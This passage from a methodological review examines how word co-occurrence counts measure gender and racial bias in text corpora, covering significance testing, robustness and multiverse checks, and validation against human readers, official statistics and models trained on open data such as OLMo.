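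*Change-point analysis of textual data* (2026) reports that, in simulations of documents whose words depend on one another, a bootstrap that resamples whole documents was the only method tested that kept the false-alarm rate at the chosen level. This method requires the original documents. On a corpus already split into sentences, like the one Valentini and colleagues prepared, a bootstrap would treat two sentences from the same biography as independent.

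### Why almost everything is significant in a large corpus

The more hits a word has, the smaller the difference that a significance test can detect. The table shows the smallest conditional ratio that is significant at the 5% level when the groups have about the same number of hits and context words:

| Hits with each group | Smallest significant ratio |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.32 |
| 10,000 | 1.03 |
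| 1,000,000 | 1.003 |

Words do not occur at exactly the same rate in any two kinds of passage. Lijffijt and colleagues quote the linguist Adam Kilgarriff's remark that for word frequencies the "null hypothesis will never be true". With enough text, the difference becomes statistically significant for almost every word, so a low p-value in a trillion-word corpus mostly reflects the size of the corpus.

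Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, argues for abandoning significance tests because corpora do not meet the assumptions needed to draw conclusions about a language from a sample of it. This objection is strongest when the corpus is all the analyst wants to describe. An analyst who has counted every document in a model's training data has no larger population to estimate, and a 3% lean in that data is a fact, even if an unimportant one. Someone who uses a sample of newspapers to study journalism in general does need an estimate of chance variation. Lijffijt and colleagues reply to the general objection that one bad assumption does not invalidate every test, and they recommend tests that treat texts as the independent units.

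Mildenberger advises filtering words by statistical significance and then ranking those that remain by the size of the difference. This avoids ranking by a test statistic, which favours frequent words, and filtering by a ratio, which favours rare ones.

### Testing thousands of words at once

At a significance level of 5%, one neutral word in twenty will look biased by chance. If all 222,144 words in the Wikipedia vocabulary were neutral, about 11,000 would still be flagged as biased. The usual remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Valentini and colleagues apply. It limits the expected share of false findings among the words reported as biased.

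The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its position in the list. With ten words and a level of 5%, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and so on up to 0.05. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.2. All four are below 0.05, but only the first three are within their limits, so the analyst reports three words.

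The correction assumes that each p-value is right. If clumped hits have made the p-values much too small, thousands of false findings can still pass. A sensible minimum count helps because words with a handful of hits could hardly ever reach significance, and testing them makes the limits stricter for the rest.

### Measuring bias in shuffled text

Valentini and colleagues tested the measure itself by shuffling all the words of Wikipedia five times and scoring each shuffled corpus. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but removes its context, so a sound measure should show no bias. They averaged each word's five scores and grouped the words by frequency.

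The embedding measures did find bias in the shuffled text. With both skip-gram and GloVe, the average male bias grew with word frequency and was large for words occurring about 10,000 times or more. Rare words had a female bias with GloVe and a slight male bias with skip-gram. Unshuffled Wikipedia shows similar patterns, so an embedding study could report that common words are associated with men when the result comes partly from the method. Valentini and colleagues suspect that embeddings pick up the difference in frequency between the group terms, since "he" occurs more than three times as often as "she".

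In a follow-up, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) found that the link between frequency and similarity persists in shuffled text and under different training settings. In a controlled experiment on gender, ethnicity and affluence, changing word frequencies could reverse the direction of a bias.

The PMI measure did much better, with a slight male lean that was roughly the same at every frequency. A shuffled corpus has no strongly female words, so the lean cannot come from a few such words pushing all the others towards men, as it might in real text. Part of it may come from the logarithm. If a count varies between 5 and 15 around an average of 10, the logarithm falls by 0.69 at the low end but rises by only 0.41 at the high end, so random variation lowers the average logarithm. The effect is stronger for smaller counts, and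 female counts are smaller. But it should fade as words become more frequent, and the lean does not, so this explanation is incomplete.

An analyst can use the average score in shuffled text as the zero point for real text. The spread of those scores is less useful, because shuffling breaks up the clumps in which words occur in real text. An interval based on that spread would be too narrow, for the same reason as the odds-ratio interval.

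## Checks that vary the choices

The intervals in the previous section hold the word lists, the context unit and the counting rule fixed. To see how far those choices move a score, an analyst changes one of them, repeats the count and compares the results. Each kind of rerun can reveal one problem and will miss others:

| Change | Problem it can reveal | Problem it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets of a list | a few listed words decide the score | a fault that runs through the whole list |
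| Leaving out one word at a time | a single word decides the score | two similar words that can stand in for each other |
| Another published list | the score depends on one researcher's selection | a fault that both lists share |
| Another context unit | the association exists only at one distance | pronouns that refer to the wrong person at every distance |
| Another formula | the lean depends on where zero lies | errors in the counts |
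| Another sample of documents | one source supplies most of the hits | words that mislead in every source |

### Leaving out words

*Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN* reports that, in embeddings, words such as "person" are closer to words for men than to words for women. In one robustness check, the researchers left out each of their 30 words for people and each of their 74 gender words in turn.

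In a pooled count, most reruns of this kind cannot fail. Take the eight female and eight male terms whose Wikipedia frequencies appeared earlier, and an attribute word that is equally common near all of them. Its male share depends almost entirely on five of the sixteen terms:

| Term left out | Male share |
|---|---|
| none | 74.8% |
| he | 60.8% |
| his | 64.5% |
| him | 73.3% |
| she | 83.6% |
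| her | 84.2% |
| any one of the other eleven | 74.3% to 75.4% |

If each rerun leaves out one gender term, a result that "held in 11 of 16 reruns" held mostly because words like "hers" and "boy" are rare, so removing them changes little. Scoring the pronouns and the nouns separately, as suggested earlier, is a harder test. Leaving out one term at a time is more useful for attribute lists, where it would show whether "secretary" alone makes a set of stereotypically female occupations lean male.

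The analyst draws a random subset of a word list, say five words from twenty, scores the corpus with it, and repeats this many times. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) suggests publishing the spread of the scores, because no list has a strong claim to be the correct one. But every subset comes from the same list, and *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025), which resampled its word lists, warns that resampling does not guarantee the same result with other plausible definitions of the concepts.

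### Swapping lists and documents

Swapping in a different list avoids that limit if the two lists have few words in common. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) concerns models that process images, but its design would also suit a count on text. The main list has 21 female and 21 male terms. One alternative list contains only pronouns and role words, many of which are also on the main list. The other contains only first names, about 100 for each gender. Agreement between the main list and the names would be much stronger evidence than its agreement with the pronouns and role words.

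Lawson, Martin and colleagues, in *Hiring women into senior leadership positions*, ran several checks on embeddings of company documents. They asked whether women became more closely associated with words such as "independent" and "decisive" after a company hired a female chief executive, and compared 11 such companies with 22 similar ones. They had left "ms" off their female list because in business documents it can also mean Mississippi, multiple sclerosis, mass spectroscopy or Microsoft. Adding it gave an average effect of 0.178 standard deviations. Leaving out one of the 11 companies at a time gave 0.224. Using only regulatory filings, without the transcripts of investor calls, gave 0.121, though they caution that having less text made those models less reliable.

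The average effect was positive in every check, but its size varied by a factor of almost two. The significance tests of these averages are much less informative than they look. One test treats 297 regressions as separate observations, but any two of them share at least nine of the 11 companies, so the repeated regressions add hardly any evidence about other companies.

The equivalent check for a direct count is to leave out a source instead of a company. For example, Chen and colleagues could recount race terms near diseases in the Pile without PubMed Central to see how much of the large majority for white terms comes from research papers.

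### Bommasani and Liang's sensitivity test

Bommasani and Liang changed one choice at a time and compared the new scores with those from their default settings. Their default gender lists have 20 words each. They cut these to three or five words, replaced the L1 distance with the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences), and replaced the usual shares with softmax, a function that exponentiates each count before turning the counts into shares. The table gives the rank correlation with the default scores, followed by R²:

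| Change | Direct count, Wikipedia | word2vec embeddings | GloVe embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of three words | 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.94 |
| Lists of five words | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.95 |
| L2 distance | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Softmax | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.90 |

They conclude that their measures are "quite stable" under these changes and contrast this with earlier findings that bias measures are highly sensitive to word lists.

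L2's perfect agreement with L1 is uninformative if the test compared two genders, as most of the paper's experiments do. If one group's share is p and the reference is equal shares, the L1 distance is 2 × |p − 0.5| and the L2 distance is √2 × |p − 0.5|. L1 is then always about 1.41 times L2, so their correlation has to be 1 on any text.

Softmax, by contrast, changes what the score measures, because a softmax share depends on the difference between two counts, whereas an ordinary share depends on their ratio. With 3 male hits and 2 female hits, the softmax male share is 73%. With 300 and 200, it is practically 100%, although the ratio is the same. If Bommasani and Liang applied softmax to unscaled counts, frequent occupations would look far more biased than rare ones, which may be why this change has the lowest correlations. Few analysts would defend that choice for text, so we can learn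 little from the result about the risk of picking one reasonable formula over another.

The list test is the most relevant of the three. A random choice of three words from the female list omits both "she" and "her" 72% of the time, and a random choice of five omits both 55% of the time. Many reruns therefore discarded most of the data, yet the occupations stayed in roughly the same order. The direct count was somewhat more sensitive to three-word lists than the embeddings were. One likely reason is that the embedding measure averages over the words on a list, so losing "she" matters no more than losing "nieces".

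### How a stable measure can also be fragile

Antoniak and Mimno found that whether two genres of book review appeared to differ could depend on which published "female" list was used. That finding is compatible with Bommasani and Liang's.

Subsets of a word list share its faults, so comparing them can't reveal a word missing from the full list. The female list that Bommasani and Liang print has "femen", the name of a feminist protest group, where the male list has "males". The intended word was presumably "females". If the program used the list as printed, no subset of it could count "females". Antoniak and Mimno compared lists from different papers, so the faults of those lists could differ.

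A high correlation, like an unchanged ranking, can also hide a shift that affects every word alike. Suppose a new list makes male terms three times as frequent relative to female terms, and the female shares of four occupations change as follows:

| | Occupation 1 | Occupation 2 | Occupation 3 | Occupation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old list | 70% | 55% | 45% | 30% |
| New list | 44% | 29% | 21% | 13% |

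Two occupations lean female under the old list and none do under the new one, even though the rank correlation is 1 and R² is 0.98, which makes the measure almost perfectly stable by the standards of the sensitivity test. Shifts like this are common with random subsets. If the analyst draws three female and three male words separately, about two draws in five will include one of the two most common pronouns for one gender and neither for the other.

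A single occupation can change direction while the overall correlation stays high. In Bommasani and Liang's test on eight occupations, "librarian" leans male in the direct count on Wikipedia but female with GloVe embeddings, where it scores 0.124. Across all eight occupations, R² between the two sets of scores is still 0.80, though it falls to 0.50 without "businesswoman", which has the highest score under both measures. Someone studying librarians should check the score for "librarian" in each rerun, because the overall correlation doesn't show whether one occupation changed direction.

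Studies of embeddings have found the same instability in single words. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) found in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* that a word and its plural can have opposite bias directions. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) reports large differences between individual words that the usual one-number summaries don't show. With the short word lists that most projects use, it found few strong reasons to claim systematic bias.

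### Two changes at once

Like most researchers, Bommasani and Liang changed one setting and kept the others at their defaults. This can miss a reversal that appears only when two settings change together.

Suppose "architect" has 100 female and 400 male hits with a full list of pronouns and nouns, and 40 female and 50 male hits with the nouns alone. Suppose also that, as in Wikipedia, male terms have about three times as many context words as female terms with the full list, and 1.4 times as many with the nouns alone.

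| | Female share of hits | Conditional ratio, female to male |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and nouns | 20% (male lean) | 0.75 (male lean) |
| Nouns only | 44% (male lean) | 1.12 (female lean) |

An analyst who starts in the top left corner and changes only the list or only the formula still finds a male lean, which confirms the original result, but changing both gives a female lean.

In this example, each change moves the score towards female, and the two together move it past the neutral point. In other cases, one choice determines the direction of another's effect. In the earlier "engineer" example, longer contexts raised the female share when mixed contexts counted for both groups but lowered it under the exclusive rule. An analyst who tested longer contexts under only one rule would wrongly expect the same effect under the other.

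### Running every defensible combination

In psychology, Steegen and colleagues (2016) pointed out that when there are several reasonable ways to process the data, a paper that reports only one result leaves out other reasonable results. They proposed multiverse analysis, in which the researcher runs all the reasonable versions and reports every result. A specification curve is a closely related method that charts the results from smallest to largest and marks underneath which choices produced each one.

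Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe four steps:

1. List every decision that could have gone differently.
2. Find legitimate alternatives for each.
3. Combine them, and remove combinations that make no sense.
4. Run the analysis for each remaining combination.

In one example, Linde and colleagues tested an earlier study which had found that news outlets cover China more in countries that trade more with it. That study counted an article as coverage of China if it contained "chinese", "china", "beijing" or "shanghai" at least once. Linde and colleagues tried a shorter list without the two cities, a minimum of ten matches instead of one, and alternatives for four other decisions, which made 144 combinations. Every estimate they obtained was positive, and about two thirds were larger than the original. Almost all the estimates too uncertain to rule out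 zero came from combining a ten-match minimum with exports as the measure of trade. Some combinations produced no estimate because the statistical software never finished. Linde and colleagues say authors seldom report this kind of failure.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a multiverse analysis to word-list co-occurrence bias. The nearest work on gender uses embeddings. Lawson and colleagues preregistered an analysis of all 27 combinations of three gender-list sizes, three trait-list sizes and three embedding sizes. They found a slightly weaker effect with longer gender lists, and suggest that the short lists mostly capture references to women in the company, while the longer ones add words about family life.

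In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) repeated their main analysis with 12 language models, though they did not run a full multiverse analysis. More abstract words and phrases were more associated with men in all 12 models, but the correlation between masculine association and concreteness ranged from −0.233 to −0.066, so the strongest estimate was 3.5 times the weakest. For single words, one model showed a small reversal.

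A multiverse of direct counts should take little computing by comparison, since it trains no models. The program can read the corpus once, save the text around every mention of an attribute word, and apply each list, context unit and counting rule to the saved passages. Only the conditional ratio needs another count, the total number of context words around each group's terms for every context unit.

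### Which combinations belong in the set

The result of a multiverse depends on which combinations the analyst includes, and Linde and colleagues describe two ways to choose them badly. One political science study ran 3.6 billion combinations, and a critic replied that most were poor models that obscured the good ones. The opposite mistake is to run many nearly identical combinations. For example, trying every window from 8 to 20 words with a single word list will give 13 similar results and make the finding seem more robust than the check justifies.

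Linde and colleagues choose the options using a distinction from Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad. Some alternatives are equally good, some are worse or measure something different, and for others nobody knows which is the case. Only equally good alternatives belong in one set. For a count of gender terms, a window of ten words and a sentence are probably equivalent. A list that treats "america" as a word for white people is worse and should be left out. Group shares and conditional ratios measure different things, so each needs its own set of results.

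These judgements are difficult even for specialists. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to run multiverse analyses of ten published papers and separately checked whether each analytical option was valid. The papers differed widely in robustness. Every specification that overturned a conclusion had passed the validity check, and in three papers the option that failed the check was the one that produced the paper's own main result.

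The proportion of combinations that agree is not the probability that a finding is true. If 18 of 24 combinations lean female, adding a near-copy of a female-leaning list will raise the proportion without adding evidence. Finding which choice separates the 18 from the other six is more useful. When Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study of friendship among schoolchildren, for example, only 47 of 324 combinations clearly supported one of its hypotheses, and 41 of those used the original measure of similarity between children, while six used an alternative.

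### What a report should contain

A reader can judge the robustness of a count only if the report makes it possible to repeat the count and shows what happens when the choices change. This takes about a page:

1. **Both word lists in full, as the program used them.** The list should include duplicates, spelling variants and the number of hits for each word. Printing lists exposes mistakes. Bommasani and Liang describe their attribute list as 104 professions, but the list in their appendix has more than 250 entries, including "dad", "teenager" and "confesses".
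2. **The context unit.** For a window, this means the number of words on each side, whether it crosses sentence boundaries, and whether the program removed any words first.
3. **The counting rule and the formula.** The report should state what happens to repeated words and mixed contexts, what the denominator is, and which reference distribution stands for "no bias".
4. **The thresholds, and how many words each one removed.** Van der Togt and colleagues had to train their models with minimum counts of 0, 10 and 100 because the original paper and its authors' emails gave inconsistent values.
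5. **The choices that the analyst varied, with reasons for including or rejecting each option.** Ideally the analyst fixes these before seeing any results, since choosing the options afterwards is another way to steer the outcome.
6. **The range of results.** This means the main score, the lowest and highest scores, the combinations that produced them, and any combinations that gave no score.

Here is how the entries might look for an invented study of "nurse" in newspaper articles:

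| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Group terms | she, her, hers, herself, woman, women; he, him, his, himself, man, men; all in lower case |
| Attribute terms | nurse, nurses (12,000 hits) |
| Context unit | ten words on each side, stopping at the end of the sentence, with no words removed |
| Counting rule | at most one hit per group for each mention; mixed contexts count for both groups |
| Score and reference | female share of hits, compared with 50% |
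| Threshold | at least 100 hits; removed no words |
| Options varied | three lists (full, nouns only, first names), four context units (five words, ten words, sentence, three sentences), two rules for mixed contexts: 24 combinations |
| Results | main score 74%; range 61% to 83%; above 50% in all 24 |
| Lowest score | first names, three sentences, mixed contexts counted for both groups |

From these entries, a reader can accept that the newspapers associate nursing with women and still doubt the figure of 74%.

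A report that compares two corpora should give the difference between them for each combination of term lists, context unit and counting rule, and the range of those differences. The corpora's own ranges can overlap even when one corpus scores as more biased in every combination. For example, if a second newspaper ranges from 55% to 78%, its range mostly overlaps the first newspaper's, but it may still score about five points lower than the first in each combination.

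## Checks against readers, official statistics and trained models

A count can give stable results in every rerun described in the previous section and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a program that assumes every "his" near "nurse" refers to the nurse will repeat the mistake with any list that contains pronouns and any window wide enough to reach them. Social scientists would call such a count reliable, because its results are stable, but not valid, because it does not measure what it is supposed to measure. Testing validity requires evidence from outside the count, and researchers have used the judgements of people who read the text, official statistics, and the behaviour of models trained on the text.

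### Human readers

Bommasani and Liang compared their word count with a reader's judgment of which gender, if any, each Wikipedia passage associates with the occupation it mentions. To check whether readers agree, they had five language-processing researchers from outside the project each label the same 40 passages about eight occupations. Agreement was 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

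The scores run from −0.5 (all male) to 0.5 (all female), so adding 0.5 to a score gives the female share:

| Occupation | Readers' score | Automatic score | Female share, readers | Female share, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpenter | −0.500 | −0.368 | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| businessman | −0.500 | −0.341 | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| soldier | −0.473 | −0.358 | 2.7% | 14.2% |
| pilot | −0.417 | −0.265 | 8.3% | 23.5% |
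| librarian | −0.105 | −0.275 | 39.5% | 22.5% |
| dancer | 0.167 | 0.039 | 66.7% | 53.9% |
| nurse | 0.373 | 0.097 | 87.3% | 59.7% |
| businesswoman | 0.500 | 0.453 | 100.0% | 95.3% |

The two methods give the same direction of lean for all eight occupations, but the size of the lean differs. The readers' score is about four times the automatic one for "dancer" and "nurse", while the automatic score for "librarian" is 2.6 times the readers'. The readers largely agreed with one another, so their uncertainty is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

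On the word lists discussed earlier, female terms make up about a quarter of the gendered words in Wikipedia. All eight automatic shares are closer to 25% than the readers' shares are, as we would expect if many of the matched words referred to someone other than the person in the job. If the gendered words referred to someone else in 44% of the counted passages about nurses, and a quarter of those words were female, the female share would fall from 87% to 60%, as it did. The same calculation puts the proportion of such passages at 53% for "carpenter" but only 6% for "businesswoman", perhaps because a passage that uses that word is usually about the businesswoman herself. It does not fully explain the result for "librarian", whose automatic share went slightly past 25%.

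As a result, the automatic count makes Wikipedia look less stereotyped than readers find it. Excluding "businessman" and "businesswoman", the average absolute score is 0.34 for the readers and 0.23 for the count. The count also makes the portrayals of nurses and dancers look much alike, with female shares six points apart, while the readers put them 21 points apart.

A trained classifier came only slightly closer to readers' scores than the word count did, with an average distance of 0.14 against 0.15. Bommasani and Liang trained a simple classifier on readers' labels, using the internal representations of the language model BERT as its input. They meant it to measure bias in those representations, but also to simulate a reader. It scored "nurse" at 0.111, close to the automatic count, and "librarian" at −0.333, further from the readers' score than the count was.

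The readers' judgements are a limited standard. Five specialists may not read as the public does, and eight occupations in one encyclopaedia cannot show how large the errors would be for diseases or race. The readers also judged each passage separately. They could tell that the nurse in a passage was a woman, but not whether reading thousands of such passages would lead someone to think of nursing as women's work.

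*On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* compares bias scores from text with the Glasgow Norms, for which people rated 5,500 words on nine scales, including gender. PMI scores correlated with the gender ratings at 0.50 for Wikipedia and 0.58 for film and television subtitles. A moderate correlation does not mean that the count is wrong, because raters draw on everything they have heard and read, which may differ from a single corpus.

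### Official statistics

The same paper compares text with two sets of US figures. One is the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015, and the other is the percentage of women among people with each of a list of names that both sexes use, from the 1990 census. The scores come from PMI and from two kinds of embeddings:

| Outside standard | Corpus | PMI | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
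| Women's share of occupations | Wikipedia | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Women's share of occupations | Subtitles | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Women's share of names | Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Women's share of names | Subtitles | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Gender ratings of words | Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Gender ratings of words | Subtitles | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

No method performs best in every comparison, so a direct count loses little by leaving out the indirect associations that embeddings use. A correlation of 0.69 means the text scores account for roughly half of the variation in the share of women across occupations.

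Valentini and colleagues also calculated correlations that give uncertain scores less weight. For PMI and occupations, this raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.79 on Wikipedia and from 0.66 to 0.81 on the subtitles, so part of the disagreement with the statistics came from noisy scores. The weighted correlations are less useful for comparing methods, because each method gives the most weight to different words. The weights depend on the number of hits for PMI and on how much the score varies with the word list for embeddings.

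Names are the cleaner test of whether a count works. When a sentence contains "Jamie" and "she", "she" often refers to Jamie, and the census gives the proportion of people with that name who are women. With occupations, a high correlation can mean several things, because a correlation does not depend on the level or the spread of the scores. Here are the female shares of three invented occupations in a workforce and in three texts:

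| | Occupation 1 | Occupation 2 | Occupation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Text A | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Text B | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Text C | 5% | 25% | 45% |

Text A describes the workforce accurately, Text B exaggerates every imbalance, and Text C leaves out half the women. All three have a correlation of exactly 1 with the workforce, so an analyst who reports only the correlation would miss the differences that a study of bias is meant to find.

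Bommasani and Liang defend the comparison with labour data on different grounds. They argue that prejudice comes from general habits of thought, so bias in writing should accompany bias in hiring, and a good measure of one should predict the other. They tested this only with embeddings. Their gender scores for embeddings of text from each decade of the twentieth century had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the labour statistics for the same decades. This is weaker evidence than it looks because there are only about ten decades, and any two quantities that move steadily in one direction over a century will be highly correlated. Across 104 professions in the 2010 census, their measure had a correlation of 0.42, lower than the 0.51, 0.55 and 0.63 of three older embedding measures.

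Labour data can reveal a faulty formula, though. One earlier embedding measure correlated at −0.65 with the historical gender figures and −0.90 with the race figures. Bommasani and Liang traced the negative correlations to the measure's definition, which adds a word's associations with the two groups instead of subtracting one from the other.

For "librarian", the count and the human readers both found a male lean in Wikipedia, though the readers found a smaller one. The count therefore had the direction right, even though most American librarians are women, so labour statistics cannot be the standard for what a text contains. Agreement with them shows that text partly mirrors employment and that the count picks this up, but it cannot show that the count is accurate for any one occupation, and disagreement is not enough to show that the count is wrong.

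Checks against medical statistics are also difficult because a disease can be common in a group that makes up few of its patients. Chen and colleagues found usable official figures for only 15 of their 89 diseases. They compared the number of hits for each racial group in the Pile with the rate of disease per 10,000 people in that group. White people had the most hits for nearly every disease, while Indigenous people often had the highest rates.

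Even an accurate text would show this mismatch between hits and disease rates. In the population figures that Hansen and colleagues use, 57.84% of Americans are white and 0.68% are Native American. If a disease is twice as common among Native Americans, there are still about 43 white patients for each Native American one, so a text that mentioned patients in proportion to their numbers would mention white people most often. To compare hits with rates, the analyst has to convert the rates into numbers of patients or divide the hits by the size of each group.

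Hansen and colleagues do not think text should match the statistics. They write that there is no ideal distribution and that strict proportionality could erase small groups such as Pacific Islanders from model output.

### Early comparisons with trained models

Much of the current interest in these counts comes from the hope that they predict how a model trained on the text will behave. Three studies from 2022 to 2024 tested this, with mixed results.

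In 2022, Bommasani and Liang compared gender bias in a sample of text from the same source as GPT-2's training data, in the model's internal representations, and in 250,000 passages it generated without a prompt. They report that the representations amplified the bias but that much of this amplification did not appear in the generated text, which was slightly less biased than the sample. Across the eight occupations, the average difference from the sample was 0.08 for the representations and 0.04 for the generated text.

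The first of these differences is hard to interpret because they scored the text with the word count and the representations with a trained classifier. In their test on Wikipedia with BERT, the classifier and the count differed by an average of 0.05, so much of the apparent amplification could come from the change in measurement method. The comparison between training text and generated text used the same count for both, and the results were close.

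Chen and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on the Pile. They wrote ten sentence templates stating that patients with a certain disease usually belong to a certain group, filled them in with every combination of disease and group, and averaged the models' scores for each combination. They then checked whether the same group ranked first for each disease in the model and in the Pile.

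For race, agreement was generally poor. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, while the Pile's counts put Indigenous people there for 86 of the 89 diseases. Only the last place, held by Pacific Islanders, matched well. For gender, larger models agreed less with the Pile. Agreement was no better for diseases with more hits in the Pile. The paper's introduction lists as a contribution that differences in the data align with the models' scores regardless of model size or design, but the results do not support this.

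The test may cause part of the mismatch. White people rank first in the Pile for 87 diseases, so the number of matches is mostly the number of diseases for which the model also ranks them first. Suppose the Pile has 60 white hits and 40 Black hits for disease A, and 90 and 10 for disease B. A model that ranks Black people first for A and white people first for B has learned which disease has the stronger link with Black people, but the test would still record a miss for A. Comparing each disease with the average for all diseases would avoid this problem. It would also remove much of the effect of the group names, since a model may give "white" a higher probability than "Pacific Islander" in a sentence about any disease.

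The comparison with official figures has a related fault. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models they tested lack grounding in medical fact, because none of them, including newer ones such as Llama 3, had a rank correlation above 0.35 with the real rates. But a sentence about who the patients "usually" are is about numbers of patients, while the official figures are rates, so a well-informed model would fail this test for many diseases.

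Hansen and colleagues (2024) compared their counts in RedPajama with patient descriptions that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. GPT-4 exaggerated some of the associations in the text. Black patients were slightly over-represented in passages about hypertension and far more so in GPT-4's descriptions, and the same was true of Asian patients and hepatitis B. Other associations were reversed. Hispanic people, for example, were under-represented in text about tuberculosis but over-represented in GPT-4's descriptions of patients with it.

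They suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a small part of the text, or reach it through a third idea, such as poverty, that a count of race terms misses. Both are possible, but the comparison cannot establish either because the counts come from a different corpus and GPT-4 had further training after it learned from raw text. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data.

### Models with open training data

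Since 2024, researchers have been able to study models released with their training data. Thaler and colleagues (2024; LREC, May 2026) studied one such model, OLMo, using HELM's distance from equal shares. The distance averaged 0.25 in the training data, Dolma, and 0.35 in text written by the base model, equivalent to splits of 75 to 25 and 85 to 15. Whatever prompts and settings they used, they found a strong correlation between each occupation's female share in the data and in the base model's text.

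The correlation is more trustworthy than the amplification. Thaler and colleagues applied an exclusive rule, which exaggerates imbalances, only to the model's text, so the rule may account for some of the rise from 0.25 to 0.35. Applying the same rule to both sides of the comparison would show how much.

They also tested two further-trained versions of OLMo. One was trained on examples of instructions and answers, and its score fell to 0.21. The other was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and it scored 0.25, the same as the original data, Dolma. The score does not record the direction of bias, which differs between the two. Dolma mostly under-represents women, while the second tuned model over-represents them in most occupations.

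Counts from the additional training data did not predict that shift. In the instruction data, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this was balanced enough, compared with Dolma, to increase the number of women in the output. That may explain why the output moved towards equality, but not why it ended up with more women than men.

Gadhia and colleagues found the same kind of shift in OLMo 3 in October 2026. They asked four successive versions of the seven-billion-parameter model to write stories about people in 15 occupations without stating the person's gender, which produced 9,600 stories. They then estimated how much each stage of further training changed the odds that the character was a woman:

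| Training stage | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

If the base model made the character a woman in 20% of stories about an occupation, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise that share to 44%. The intervals overlap heavily, so the evidence that further training raised the odds is much stronger than the evidence that each successive stage raised them further.

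Most of the characters' occupations kept their gender stereotypes. The odds that a character was female were 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter. The model also chose women more often than their share of workers in the 2025 labour statistics, except in the most male-dominated jobs.

Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither the small surplus of female words in the instruction data nor the male lean of most occupations in it explains the rise. But they did not run counts on the data for the two later stages or on the far larger corpus used to train the base model.

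The two OLMo studies disagree about the base models. Thaler and colleagues found that theirs generated too few women, while Gadhia and colleagues found that theirs generated more women than the labour statistics show for nearly all of 84 occupations. The models had different training data, but the studies also used different prompts. One asked for continuations of sentences such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...", while the other asked for a life story with missing details such as name and gender filled in. A prompt that mentions gender may produce a different answer from one that does not. Measuring a model therefore involves choices, as measuring a corpus does, and a mismatch between the two can come from either measurement.

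Yahia and colleagues (November 2026) provide the broadest evidence for counts. Each model's preference for stereotyped sentences was positively correlated with co-occurrence in its training corpus, across several kinds of bias and families of models. The correlation rose early in training, as the model rapidly got better at predicting text, and largely persisted through further training. This fits the findings on OLMo 3, because a model can write more women in every occupation while keeping the occupations in much the same order.

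### A poor guide or a poor count?

There are two ways to read the mixed record. Perhaps counts are a poor guide to what models learn, or perhaps some researchers made the counts, or the comparisons, badly. The table shows how far each study compared like with like:

| Study | Text counted | Measure applied to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and Liang | sample matching the training data | the same count on generated text | small differences |
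| Chen and colleagues | the models' own training data | scores for template sentences | poor match for race |
| Hansen and colleagues | a different corpus | racial mix of generated patients | some links exaggerated, some reversed |
| Thaler and colleagues | sample of the training data | similar count, stricter rule | strong correlation for the base model |
| Gadhia and colleagues | instruction data only | gender of characters in stories | counts do not explain the shift |
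| Yahia and colleagues | the models' own training data | preference for stereotyped sentences | positive correlation |

The worst results for base models come from the medical studies. These also had the least reliable counts, since their race terms include "white" and "Black" in every sense of the words. Gender counts from a model's own training data do better, probably because pronouns are common and rarely ambiguous. The poor match in the Pile is therefore weak evidence against counting in general.

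Even a better count could not predict every difference between models, because it gives the same result for all models trained on the same data. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) describes Ettin, a set of models of different sizes that were all trained on the same data. Some are encoders, which learn to fill in missing words, and others are decoders, which learn to predict the next word. Each model chose a pronoun in a set of Winogender sentences divided evenly between stereotypically male and stereotypically female pronouns. Both designs strongly favoured male pronouns, decoders slightly more so, while encoders chose neutral pronouns more often. Larger decoders used fewer male pronouns.

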